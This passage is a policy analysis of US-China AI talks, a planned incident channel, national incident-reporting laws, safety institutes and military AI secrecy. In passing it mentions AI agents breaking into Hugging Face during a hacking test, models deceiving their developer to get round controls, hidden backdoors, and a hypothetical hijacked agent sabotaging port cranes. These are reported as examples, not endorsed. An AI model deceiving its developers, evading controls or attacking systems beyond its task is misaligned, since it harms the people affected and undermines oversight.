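|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Choice of term | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Not in the list of eight points |

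The sentences on the dialogue and the channel are so alike that officials had probably settled them together. The two sides differ on what to call the technology. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, and Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry's reply that it "respects the US side's wording", which does not adopt the term. An official who wanted to avoid sending a notice could later argue that an "SI incident" must involve a system smarter than people, which would exclude a hijacked e-mail assistant.

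Both governments wrote of the "next" meeting, which implies that one had already happened. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* reports that China's commerce ministry counted the New York meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. UDN's *陸商務部：中美第8輪經貿磋商達成多項共識 就AI議題首次對話* adds that the ministry named He and Bessent as the two leads. Diplomats had led the Geneva talks. Trade officials have more power to strike bargains, but they also negotiate over tariffs, and neither a finance minister nor a vice premier is the right person to receive an urgent technical warning.

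The US and Chinese governments want different things from the dialogue. China's foreign ministry linked it to a central role for the United Nations in governing AI (Yeni Şafak, *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*). Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Trump said before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. But at the White House, Xi called for AI to stay under human control at all times (Khaleej Times, 2026, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*).

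### What Bessent reported from Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again for an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The newspaper's report of the meeting, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, mentions no such exchange and describes the incident channel as agreed only in principle, with its scope and operation still unclear.

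A day later, Bessent told the television channel CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that this agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump told reporters he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", but both accounts come from the US government.

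The Chinese account is compatible with Bessent's but much vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's report that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". That could refer to chatbots, power grids or missiles. Xi may have agreed to more in private, which Beijing may have chosen not to publish. Until a Chinese official confirms the military promise, it is best described as something Bessent says Xi accepted.

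Even on Bessent's account, the promise is unclear. Its first half covers "any military decisions", which would include a drone choosing a target, but its second half covers only "major military actions", which would leave smaller attacks to machines. In the same interview, he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A general who approved an invasion would satisfy that condition even if software then chose every target. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to depend on a machine's recommendations unless their governments define which decisions humans must make. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

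The long-running dispute over chips continued but did not dominate the meeting this time. On 16 November the United States moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad, and China threatened countermeasures. China's summary of the Shenzhen talks did not mention the dispute. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) says the leaders are expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They also have to decide there what to do about the tariff truce, which expires on 10 January 2027.

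### What each promise requires

The agreements look more alike when one asks what information has to cross the border and who has to send it.

| Agreement | Information that must pass | Sender | How the other side could see compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | None, though signatories encourage developers to explain their tests | Companies, if they choose | By reading what companies publish |
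| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Views on risk | Diplomats and security officials | By attending the talks |
| Nuclear decisions, November 2024 | None | Nobody | No agreed method |
| Dialogue, September 2026 | Views on risks and benefits | Unspecified | Meetings take place or they do not |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Notice of incidents, which neither text defines | Unspecified | Only if the incident comes to light in another way |
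| Military decisions, November 2026, on Bessent's account | None | Nobody | No agreed method |

Only the incident channel requires a government to pass on a safety finding. A government that withheld one would risk embarrassment if the victim later announced the attack, as Hugging Face did in July 2026. The risk would be much lower for an accident inside an army. Governments will therefore probably use the channel to report civilian incidents that would have become public anyway, and the main benefit will be that other governments learn of them sooner.

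The two promises about human control are even harder to check. A rival would have to see inside another country's chain of command, which is among the things armies guard most closely. Even an inspector who watched an officer press a button could not tell whether the officer had thought about the decision.

### What an incident channel needs before it can work

Suppose somebody hijacks an American company's AI agent, and the agent breaks into the network of a hospital in Chengdu. A warning would reach the hospital only if the company noticed and told the US government, officials in Washington judged the event serious enough, and somebody sent a message that a Chinese official read and passed on. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, described similar requirements in an interview with VOA. He said both countries would first need rules that make large AI companies report serious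 incidents at home. They would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other and probably assign technical staff to the work.

Governments can share AI incidents through the channel only if companies first report them at home. Until OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, Washington could have told Beijing only that an unknown attacker was at work, even over a perfect line. China already requires companies to report software flaws within 48 hours, which shows that Beijing can impose a reporting duty, but foreign companies might hesitate to comply if intelligence officers could also see their incident reports.

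Specialists disagree about the threshold. Triolo suggests that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. The Hugging Face attack would then qualify, but the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal would not, because it happened in neither country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital, which would probably exclude both cases. Bessent originally proposed covering incidents that amount to national security events, which would leave each government to decide what qualifies. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear after the summit which incidents would qualify or what a notice would contain.

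A low threshold would produce many trivial notices, and staff might stop reading them carefully. A high one could leave the line unused for years, and nobody would know whether it worked. The governments could partly avoid this problem by exchanging regular test messages and brief reports of lesser incidents, which would also let the staff get to know each other.

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks with AI. The distinction matters because the government affected may not know which it faces, and a warning from the other side can help it decide. Suppose Chinese analysts find an American AI agent inside a power company and think there is a 10% chance that it got there by accident. Suppose also that Washington sends a warning after 80% of real accidents and falsely reports 20% of deliberate intrusions as accidents. If a warning arrives,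 the chance that the intrusion was an accident rises to 31%. If Washington lied about only 2% of deliberate intrusions, the chance would rise to 82%. A warning channel is therefore much more useful between governments that have used it honestly before.

With the first set of figures, the analysts would also lower their estimate of the chance of an accident from 10% to under 3% if no notice came. So if a government joins the channel and then fails to report a real accident, perhaps because the company told nobody, the accident looks more like an attack. This is another reason to require companies to report first.

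Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in periods of tension, but that its survival depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information. The hospital could act on a first notice that gave only the time, the systems affected, whether the agent was still active and how to block it. An explanation of why the agent failed could follow once engineers had removed details that would help someone repeat the attack. The two governments would also need a rule that lets officials pass a confidential warning to engineers who have no clearance.

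### What happened when earlier hotlines rang

The emergency phone lines between the United States and China have a poor record. The two countries set up a line between their presidents in 1998. When American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, which Washington called a mistake, President Jiang Zemin did not speak to President Clinton for a week. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island, and for hours Chinese officials did not respond to the American ambassador's calls. The defence ministries opened their own line in 2008, and China refused the American defence secretary's call on it during the balloon crisis of 2023. Kurt Campbell, who ran Asia policy in Biden's White House, said in 2021 that the few times Americans had used the hotlines, the phones had rung for hours in an empty room.

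China has also cut off contact on purpose. In August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, it cancelled several regular military talks. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside in November 2023 to restore them, but the first call between regional commanders did not take place until September 2024.

Several explanations fit this record. Chinese officers generally can't discuss a crisis until the party leadership has settled its position, so a quick answer may be impossible. Refusing to talk is also an easy way to show anger. Some Chinese analysts also argue that reliable hotlines would encourage American forces to take more risks near China's coast, since a call could always limit the damage. This would be a form of risk compensation, which might apply to AI too. A laboratory that counted on a quick apology to Beijing could be less careful about where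 its AI agents operated.

Calls between the US and Chinese militaries have sometimes got through. In October 2020, American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared a US attack, and General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, telephoned his counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to say that none was coming. He called again in January 2021. When the calls became public, Milley's critics at home accused him of exceeding his authority. Staff on an AI channel would need written authority to send a warning, because otherwise they might wait too long for permission.

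The closest precedent for AI is the cyber agreement of September 2015, in which Obama and Xi promised that their governments would respond to requests for help with malicious cyber activity. The agreement included a hotline for problems with those requests, but the talks that supported the agreement lapsed in Trump's first term. Washington and Moscow have had more success with a more modest arrangement. Since 1988, they have run centres, staffed day and night, that exchange written notices about missile launches and other military activities. When Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, it said it would keep sending launch notices under a separate agreement.

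The second model suits an AI warning better because a written notice can be useful without anyone in Beijing picking up a telephone or taking a political position. A duty officer only has to read it and pass it on. Separately, the two militaries agreed in September 2026 to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible, according to Xinhua. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes this only as faster work on the subject, and neither government has said whether the memorandum will cover accidents with military AI.

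Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they build institutions that can settle disputes without the presidents. The AI channel had not yet met that standard in November 2026, because neither government had named the people who would run it.

### How much further the governments could go

VOA reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, argued that the modest results of September 2026 could be close to the most that US-China relations allow. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so each has a strong reason to avoid restraints. He still expects talks to help both governments understand the risks.

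Other sceptics worry that Washington would concede too much. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at Biden's State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts Chinese claims to have little interest in the most powerful AI, and thinks China is behind because it lacks computing power. The Los Angeles Times describes a familiar pattern in which Beijing pleads that it is behind and wins better terms, giving China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the Obama-era cyber talks as examples. That argument is stronger against a treaty that limits AI than against a warning line, which would involve few terms to negotiate.

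The sceptics have a good case so far, since three years of meetings have produced no published notice and no definition of an incident. But predictions of a fixed limit on cooperation have already been wrong once. In May 2026 Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said that formal talks with China on governing AI had almost no support among US policymakers. Four months later Trump agreed to a dialogue and a channel.

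Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment is more hopeful about the same rivalry. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own systems safer because that serves its own security, whatever the other does. Talks would support this by letting the two countries share some methods and learn what the other is doing. Without that knowledge, each will assume that the other has abandoned caution to win the race. Sheehan thinks officials can usually tell from a long conversation whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk, even if they cannot tell what it will do. He does not ask them to trust each other's promises.

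He also insists that China should not be offered chips in return for more safety. A government that improved safety only as a concession would do it half-heartedly, he says, and if Chinese officials want only such a bargain, the Americans should leave. Refusing to bargain would avoid a repeat of Geneva, but it would also remove the incentive that Beijing has most wanted. Success would then depend on whether China wants safer AI for its own reasons. Its detailed domestic rules suggest that it wants to control AI, but many of them began as controls on online information, so they are weaker evidence that it worries about runaway systems.

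Sheehan favors sharing ways to test models for dangerous abilities, such as evading human control. He suggests that a technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable would probably be worth giving to an adversary. One reason for caution about this rule is that, in the risk compensation model's example, a safety gain of about that size was enough to end both rivals' restraint. A test is less likely to have this effect than a safer design, because it can also reveal that a system is too dangerous to use. Where direct exchange seems too risky, Sheehan would have officials compare general approaches to testing instead.

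Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic aim is a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home. Such a conversation is easy to arrange, but Chinese engineers would learn little from it that they cannot already read in English.

Some former American officials defend AI safety talks for another reason, which Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. They believe the talks give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This may be the argument most likely to persuade a sceptical Congress, but Chinese officials can read it too, which gives them a reason to send delegates who know very little.

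## Why national rules and safety institutes diverge

Governments differ on which AI incidents companies must report at home, and so on what they could share through an incident channel. Since 2021 they have written separate rules for AI, set up separate testing bodies and founded competing international organisations. Most of the differences come from ordinary decisions, such as which danger to deal with first and which office to put in charge, and few from a wish to keep findings from each other.

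### Similar words for different hazards

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful comparison of American and Chinese AI documents. It covers 30 Chinese and 14 American documents collected in April 2024, including regulations, technical standards and company papers. Researchers fluent in both languages picked out 430 passages about a risk or a way of governing AI, and two of them graded how far the countries agreed on each topic.

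| Agreement | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users lack information about a system; systems are unreliable | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies and experts |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; decisions nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model tests; simulated attacks |
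| Weak | Loss of privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on data and computing power; legal liability; pilot schemes |

The two countries agree most on goals that require little sacrifice from either, such as reliable products, and least on several practical duties. One of these duties is disclosing information, which any exchange of safety findings depends on.

A grade of "moderate" can also hide a large difference. American and Chinese documents both mention dangerous chemicals. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI focused on how much an AI system would add to what a would-be weapon maker could already do with the internet. CAICT, a research body under China's industry ministry, listed hazardous chemicals in its safety tests under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. That category is about what a model is allowed to write, so an American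 tester who learned that a model had passed would still not know whether it could help somebody make a weapon.

Differences in what countries mean by AI safety are easy to miss in Chinese because the word *anquan* means both safety, in the sense of preventing accidents, and security, in the sense of protection from enemies. Chinese officials can therefore discuss runaway AI, stolen data and banned political content under one heading. An American who asks about AI safety may get an answer about censorship, and both sides may think they have discussed the same thing.

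The word does not explain why the priorities differ, since Chinese writers can be specific when they want to. TC260, a Chinese standards committee, mentioned AI-made chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 draft safety standard, then removed the reference from a later draft. A governance framework published under the committee's name in September 2025 discussed weapons knowledge and loss of human control. Official priorities can change within a year or two, so any comparison of documents quickly becomes outdated.

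This study has dated more than most because many of its American passages come from Biden's executive order, which President Trump has since rescinded. The executive branch supplied 161 of the 189 American passages and companies only 22, while companies supplied 115 of the 241 Chinese passages. The study therefore largely compares a president's order with Chinese company documents. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge their reliance on the order, and add that a shared concern is not necessarily the most valuable thing to discuss.

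They recommend that governments discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep advanced AI from terrorists and criminals. Standards bodies would deal with the reliability of ordinary commercial products and leave national security out. This division fits Bucknall and colleagues' view that shared protocols are among the safest things for rivals to work on together.

### Agencies extend the rules they already have

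A government that needs rules quickly usually gives the work to the agency whose existing work is closest. In China this was the Cyberspace Administration, which controls online content. It wrote rules for recommendation algorithms in 2021, synthetic media in 2022 and generative AI in 2023. Providers whose services could sway public opinion must file their algorithms and a security assessment with the agency. According to Sheehan, regulators then used the same tools to require labels on AI-generated content and to restrict companion chatbots, and are now starting to regulate AI agents.

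These rules still reflect their origins. Under the 2023 rules, a provider that discovers its model producing illegal content must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. This instruction is clear when a chatbot gives a forbidden political answer, but it fits much less well when somebody hijacks an agent and uses it to break into a factory.

The United States had no such regulator to build on. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has no power to punish companies, wrote a voluntary guide to managing AI risks. The Federal Trade Commission applied its existing powers over misleading advertising to claims about AI. Biden's order required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, but that duty ended with the order. California's 2025 law covers models above the same threshold.

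California sends its reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which also handles earthquakes and wildfires. New York created an office within its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The European Union modelled much of its AI Act on product safety law, which requires manufacturers to tell a national authority when their products injure someone. It also created an AI Office to oversee the most powerful models.

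Each choice of agency was reasonable at home, but the agencies will record the same accident differently because a content regulator looks for banned output, an emergency office for deaths and destruction, and a product regulator for defective goods. They also have few natural counterparts abroad. California's emergency planners have no reason to know anyone at the Cyberspace Administration of China, let alone trust them with a confidential report.

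### Where incident reports go

The table below compares the main reporting duties. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, an archive of AI laws, reproduces the Californian text. IRMI, a publisher of insurance guidance, sets out the New York rules, which take effect on 1 January 2027. The European row covers the most powerful general-purpose models, and its deadlines in days come from a code of practice that companies may sign to show they comply with the law. The Chinese row shows the general rules for network incidents, in force since November 2025, because they cover more AI accidents than the duty to report illegal content does.

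| | What must be reported | Deadline | Who receives it | Confidentiality | Sharing abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Death; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay; under the code, 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cyber breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other harm | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Officials must protect trade secrets and security information | Allowed with regulators in countries that have a confidentiality agreement |
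| China | Network incidents above a set severity, whatever the cause | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other operators | The supervising agency and police, or the provincial internet regulator | General secrecy laws | No provision in these rules |
| California | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with a model's inner values; harm from a catastrophic risk; dangerous deception of the developer by a model | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority in urgent cases | Exempt from public records requests | None; officials may pass reports to state bodies and the federal government |
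| New York | Closely follows California | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The new office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority in urgent cases | Exempt from public records requests | None specified; the office may pass reports to "other governmental entities" |

California and New York both set a high threshold for catastrophic risk. According to *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, both states define it as a danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 injured nobody, so Californian law would cover it only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get round its controls in a way that made a catastrophe much more likely. The law excludes deception during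 a test designed to provoke it. The agents were in a test of hacking ability, and lawyers could argue either way about whether that exclusion applies.

Only the European law explicitly provides a way to share reports with other countries. This could work between the EU and Japan, for example, but an agreement with China is much harder to imagine. Software flaws reported in China can reach its intelligence service, and European regulators would have to be satisfied that the reports they shared would not.

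The text published by the New York State Senate does not explicitly limit "other governmental entities" to American ones, which leaves a little room to share reports with foreign governments. But state officials have little to gain from sending a sensitive report to a foreign ministry, and foreign relations are the federal government's responsibility. State officials could still choose to send a report to federal officials, who could choose to pass it to the Chinese government through the incident channel.

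Other countries will eventually see summaries of these reports. Starting in January 2027, California must produce a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and New York must do the same starting in January 2028. The summaries will combine incidents and leave out names, and officials must remove anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. An engineer in Shanghai might learn from a summary that several agents had failed in the same way, but not how to fix them.

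New York's law also exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models. A professor there who discovers a fault does not have to report it to the state and can publish it immediately.

### Who would know after 72 hours

Suppose that in February 2027 an outsider hijacks an AI agent that runs on a Californian company's most powerful model. Early on a Monday, the agent shuts down the crane software at two container terminals, one in Antwerp and one in Ningbo, China. The shutdown causes $40 million of damage but no injuries. At noon that day, the company's engineers discover that their model caused it. The company sells its services in Europe and New York and has signed the European code.

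The next table shows what each party would know by noon on Thursday if everyone obeyed the law but volunteered nothing. The last column assumes that a falling container also killed a worker in Ningbo.

| | No injuries | One death in Ningbo |
|---|---|---|
| The company | The cause | The cause |
| Chinese authorities | That somebody attacked the Ningbo terminal | The same, and the death |
| Belgian cyber authority | That somebody attacked the Antwerp terminal | The same |
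| EU AI Office | The cause, if the company treats the disruption as irreversible | The same |
| New York | Nothing | The cause |
| California | Nothing | Possibly nothing |
| US federal government | Nothing | The cause, if New York passes it on |

The Chinese authorities hear first, because the terminal must report within hours. In Antwerp, a separate EU law on network security gives the operator 24 hours to send a warning. But both operators can describe only what happened to their cranes. They do not know that an AI agent did it, or that the same hidden command could work again elsewhere.

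The company does know, and the code gives it two days, until Thursday, to tell Brussels if the disruption of infrastructure is serious and *irreversible*. If the cranes are running again by Tuesday, the company can classify the event as a cyber breach and report it on Saturday.

In the United States, a death would probably make the event reportable in both New York and California as a loss of control that caused a death, although a company might dispute that a hijacked agent counts as a loss of control under the law. The developer would have to report to New York by Thursday but might have another 12 days to report to California. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) identifies this gap as one of the marked differences between the two laws. A New York court can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure to report, but this is a weak threat because the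 law counts developers as large only if their yearly revenue exceeds $500 million.

None of these laws would get information about the cause to Ningbo, where it would be most useful. Both state laws require the company to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the agent still threatens lives. For a port in Ningbo, that could be the Chinese police, but an American company's lawyers would be more likely to call the FBI. The terminal's best hope is that the company calls it directly, publishes a warning, or persuades Washington to use the incident channel.

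Shorter reporting deadlines would help less than they seem to, because the American ones start only when the company discovers an incident, which took OpenAI nine days in the Hugging Face case.

A federal law could at least send the reports to the government that runs the channel. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026 for developers of models above the same 10^26 threshold. As introduced, the bill would have stopped states from adding their own incident-reporting duties. In November, one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed allowing stricter state laws. Congress had not passed the bill by the end of that month.

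### How the safety institutes drifted apart

AI safety institutes seem better placed than these offices to pass findings between countries, because their engineers can check a warning by trying to reproduce the problem. Britain and the United States each announced an institute in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit. Agreements with companies allowed both institutes to test some models before release.

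Governments then changed the institutes' names and some of their work. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, the American vice president, JD Vance, said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Later that week Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on cyberattacks, weapons and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The usual Chinese translation of the old name also fits the new one, because the same Chinese word can mean "safety" or "security".

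In June 2025 the American body also dropped "safety" from its name and became CAISI. Its new mission kept voluntary testing for cyber and biological risks but added the assessment of foreign AI systems, including checks for hidden backdoors and malign influence. The Commerce Department also asked it to guard against foreign regulation that burdened American companies. In the evaluation that found DeepSeek's models easier to hijack, published that September, CAISI also measured how often they repeated the Chinese Communist Party's account of events. Chinese engineers could use the hijacking result, but they had good reason to check it first, because it came from an agency with a duty to help American firms compete and appeared in a report that presented DeepSeek as a danger to its customers.

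China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025 as a network of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. It represents China in discussions abroad and leaves most of the testing to its members. Foreign scientists therefore have several people to talk to, some of whom advise ministries, but CAISI has no single Chinese equivalent with a similar legal position, staff and access to unreleased models. A finding sent to the association might reach the right Chinese engineer quickly or stop with a professor who has no influence over any developer.

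An international network of AI safety institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China was not among them. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, so its name, too, no longer includes the word "safety".

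The network's joint tests mattered more for their methods than for their scores. In the first, several institutes ran the same questions on one of Meta's Llama models to see whether they got the same results. In the next, institutes tested two other models in ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese, and found that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English. In a third, in 2025, they tested whether AI agents would leak sensitive information, commit fraud or carry out cyberattacks. Institutes learn from exercises like these which differences in results come from the model and which come from translation, settings or the person marking the answers. They can then judge a partner's warning much faster.

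No Chinese institute has taken part in the joint testing exercises. The first two used models that anyone can download, so a laboratory in Shanghai could repeat much of the work and publish its own results. But it would miss the conversations in which the testers worked out why their results differed, and with them the sort of tacit knowledge that Ding found hard to convey in writing.

### Competing for members

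China has meanwhile founded its own organisation. Xi Jinping promoted the idea at the Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea in November 2025. The United States had already rejected efforts to regulate AI through international bodies, according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

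China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes the new organization as a push to shape governance outside the United Nations system, but the Chinese government presents it as compatible with the UN. The founding agreement includes a promise to uphold the UN Charter, and Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes Secretary-General António Guterres, who attended, calling the organization a "natural development" of an earlier initiative by Xi. The agreement's stated aim of "beneficial, safe and fair" AI is too broad to show whether members will report failures to each other.

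The United States is gathering partners for a different purpose. On 15 November 2026 it signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. According to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*, the declaration is about protecting sensitive technology, critical infrastructure and supply chains. News' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) reported that four days later, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump told an audience that included Xi that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. In the same speech he called for great care with the technology's "bad elements". He objected to common rules, which does not rule out the bilateral dialogue and incident channel his government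 had agreed with China.

No country belongs to both groups, if the full list of WAICO's founders in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up* is right. The site usually covers cars and technology, but its list includes every founder that Xinhua and China Economic Review name.

China and the United States each have something to offer other countries. China has promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, and it encourages them to use open-source models. The Daily Jagran (2026), an Indian newspaper, reports that Xi also proposed a shared AI community and cloud platform for BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. The United States can offer a place in the supply chain for advanced chips. A country that accepts training from one side will probably also adopt its tests and its definition of an incident.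 The resulting differences between countries cause problems only when two regulators need to compare records of the same failure.

Some governments have ties to both camps. Kenya helped found the network of safety institutes and is also listed as a founder of WAICO. India signed the San Francisco Declaration but also hosted the BRICS summit where Xi made his proposal, and it prefers flexible rules to uniform international ones. Such countries could pass on test methods and general failure modes, which lose little when shared through a third party. They would be poorly suited to passing on a specific vulnerability, because each additional government that sees it increases the risk of a leak.

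### When different rules are useful

Variety in rules can also make AI safer. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, argues in Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, that states are "laboratories of democracy" that can try different approaches and show Congress what works. He objected to a proposal to suspend state rules for three years because "three years is a lifetime in AI". The same argument applies to countries. Sheehan believes American officials could learn from China's system of registering and testing models without copying its censorship. He says the system did not dramatically slow innovation in China.

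Different tests also miss different faults. Suppose two countries test the same agent, and each test independently misses 20% of the dangerous faults. Together, the tests would miss only 4%, while a single shared test would miss 20%. This is a good reason for institutes to compare their methods without merging them.

The main objection to varied rules comes from companies. Matt Schruers, who heads an American technology trade group, points to states that require a website to check users' ages while restricting the personal data it could use to do so. He also worries that states will define AI products differently and that small firms will suffer most. His group counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. It also claims that a single national standard would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but that figure depends on the group's assumptions about how fast businesses adopt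 AI.

For rival powers, secrecy is a bigger obstacle than cost. In the example, the two countries reduce their miss rate to 4% only if they share their results. Otherwise each still misses 20%, as it would with a common test. Sharing matters for reporting laws too. By 2029, other governments could check whether New York's 72-hour reports were less accurate than those California received after 15 days and set their own deadlines accordingly, but they would need more than anonymous yearly totals to do so.

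Governments could make incident reports comparable without adopting a common law. California and New York already ask for the same four things: the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it arose from the company's internal use of the model. Officials in Brussels and Beijing could add such a summary to their own forms without changing who has to report or how quickly. The reason an incident qualifies would cause the most trouble, because an incident that qualifies in China after an hour may never qualify in California.

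## What can be learned about military AI from open sources

The reporting laws apply to companies and mostly don't cover armed forces. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts AI systems that serve only military purposes. Outsiders who want to know how military AI fails depend on what armed forces choose to publish, what they reveal when they buy equipment, and what researchers can work out from the civilian models that soldiers also use.

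### What secrecy removes from view

If an army installs an AI agent that reads intelligence reports and suggests targets, outsiders can often learn that the project exists, which company won the contract and roughly what the agent is for. Classification normally hides the agent's error rate in tests, its training data, its confidence threshold for flagging a target, the systems it can reach and the record of its mistakes. Anyone judging whether the agent is safe would need most of this information.

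Militaries also withhold unclassified material. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes the Pentagon's April 2026 revision of American targeting rules. The document is unclassified, but the latest public version dates from 2018. The new version refers to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and the public knows this only because a journalist read a copy.

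The classified share of military AI is unknown. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported in 2022 that the Pentagon had listed 685 AI projects, but the list left out classified ones. The main studies of Chinese military AI purchases also leave out classified ones.

### American rules, tests and audits

The Pentagon's best-known public rules are in Directive 3000.09, which covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The department issued it in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The current text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), is meant to make failures rarer and less harmful. It requires senior officials to review the most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Designers must also show operators the system's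 status clearly and give them an obvious way to switch functions off (Department of Defense, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*).

Even the 2012 version listed ways such weapons can fail, including jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield", according to the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that tracks government secrecy. The United States has therefore published general failure modes for its own weapons for 14 years, without saying which weapons have which failure modes. According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group but no major new limits.

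*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but in November the 2023 text still appeared to be the latest public version. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover the whole chain of software that leads to a strike. At present, a program that only recommends targets largely escapes the directive because a person still orders the attack. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* adds that the term "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning, which makes any count of them unreliable.

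The directive sets out rules for review but does not list the weapons that have passed it. A 2024 law requires yearly reports on approvals, but these go to Congress. China has no known public policy as detailed as the directive.

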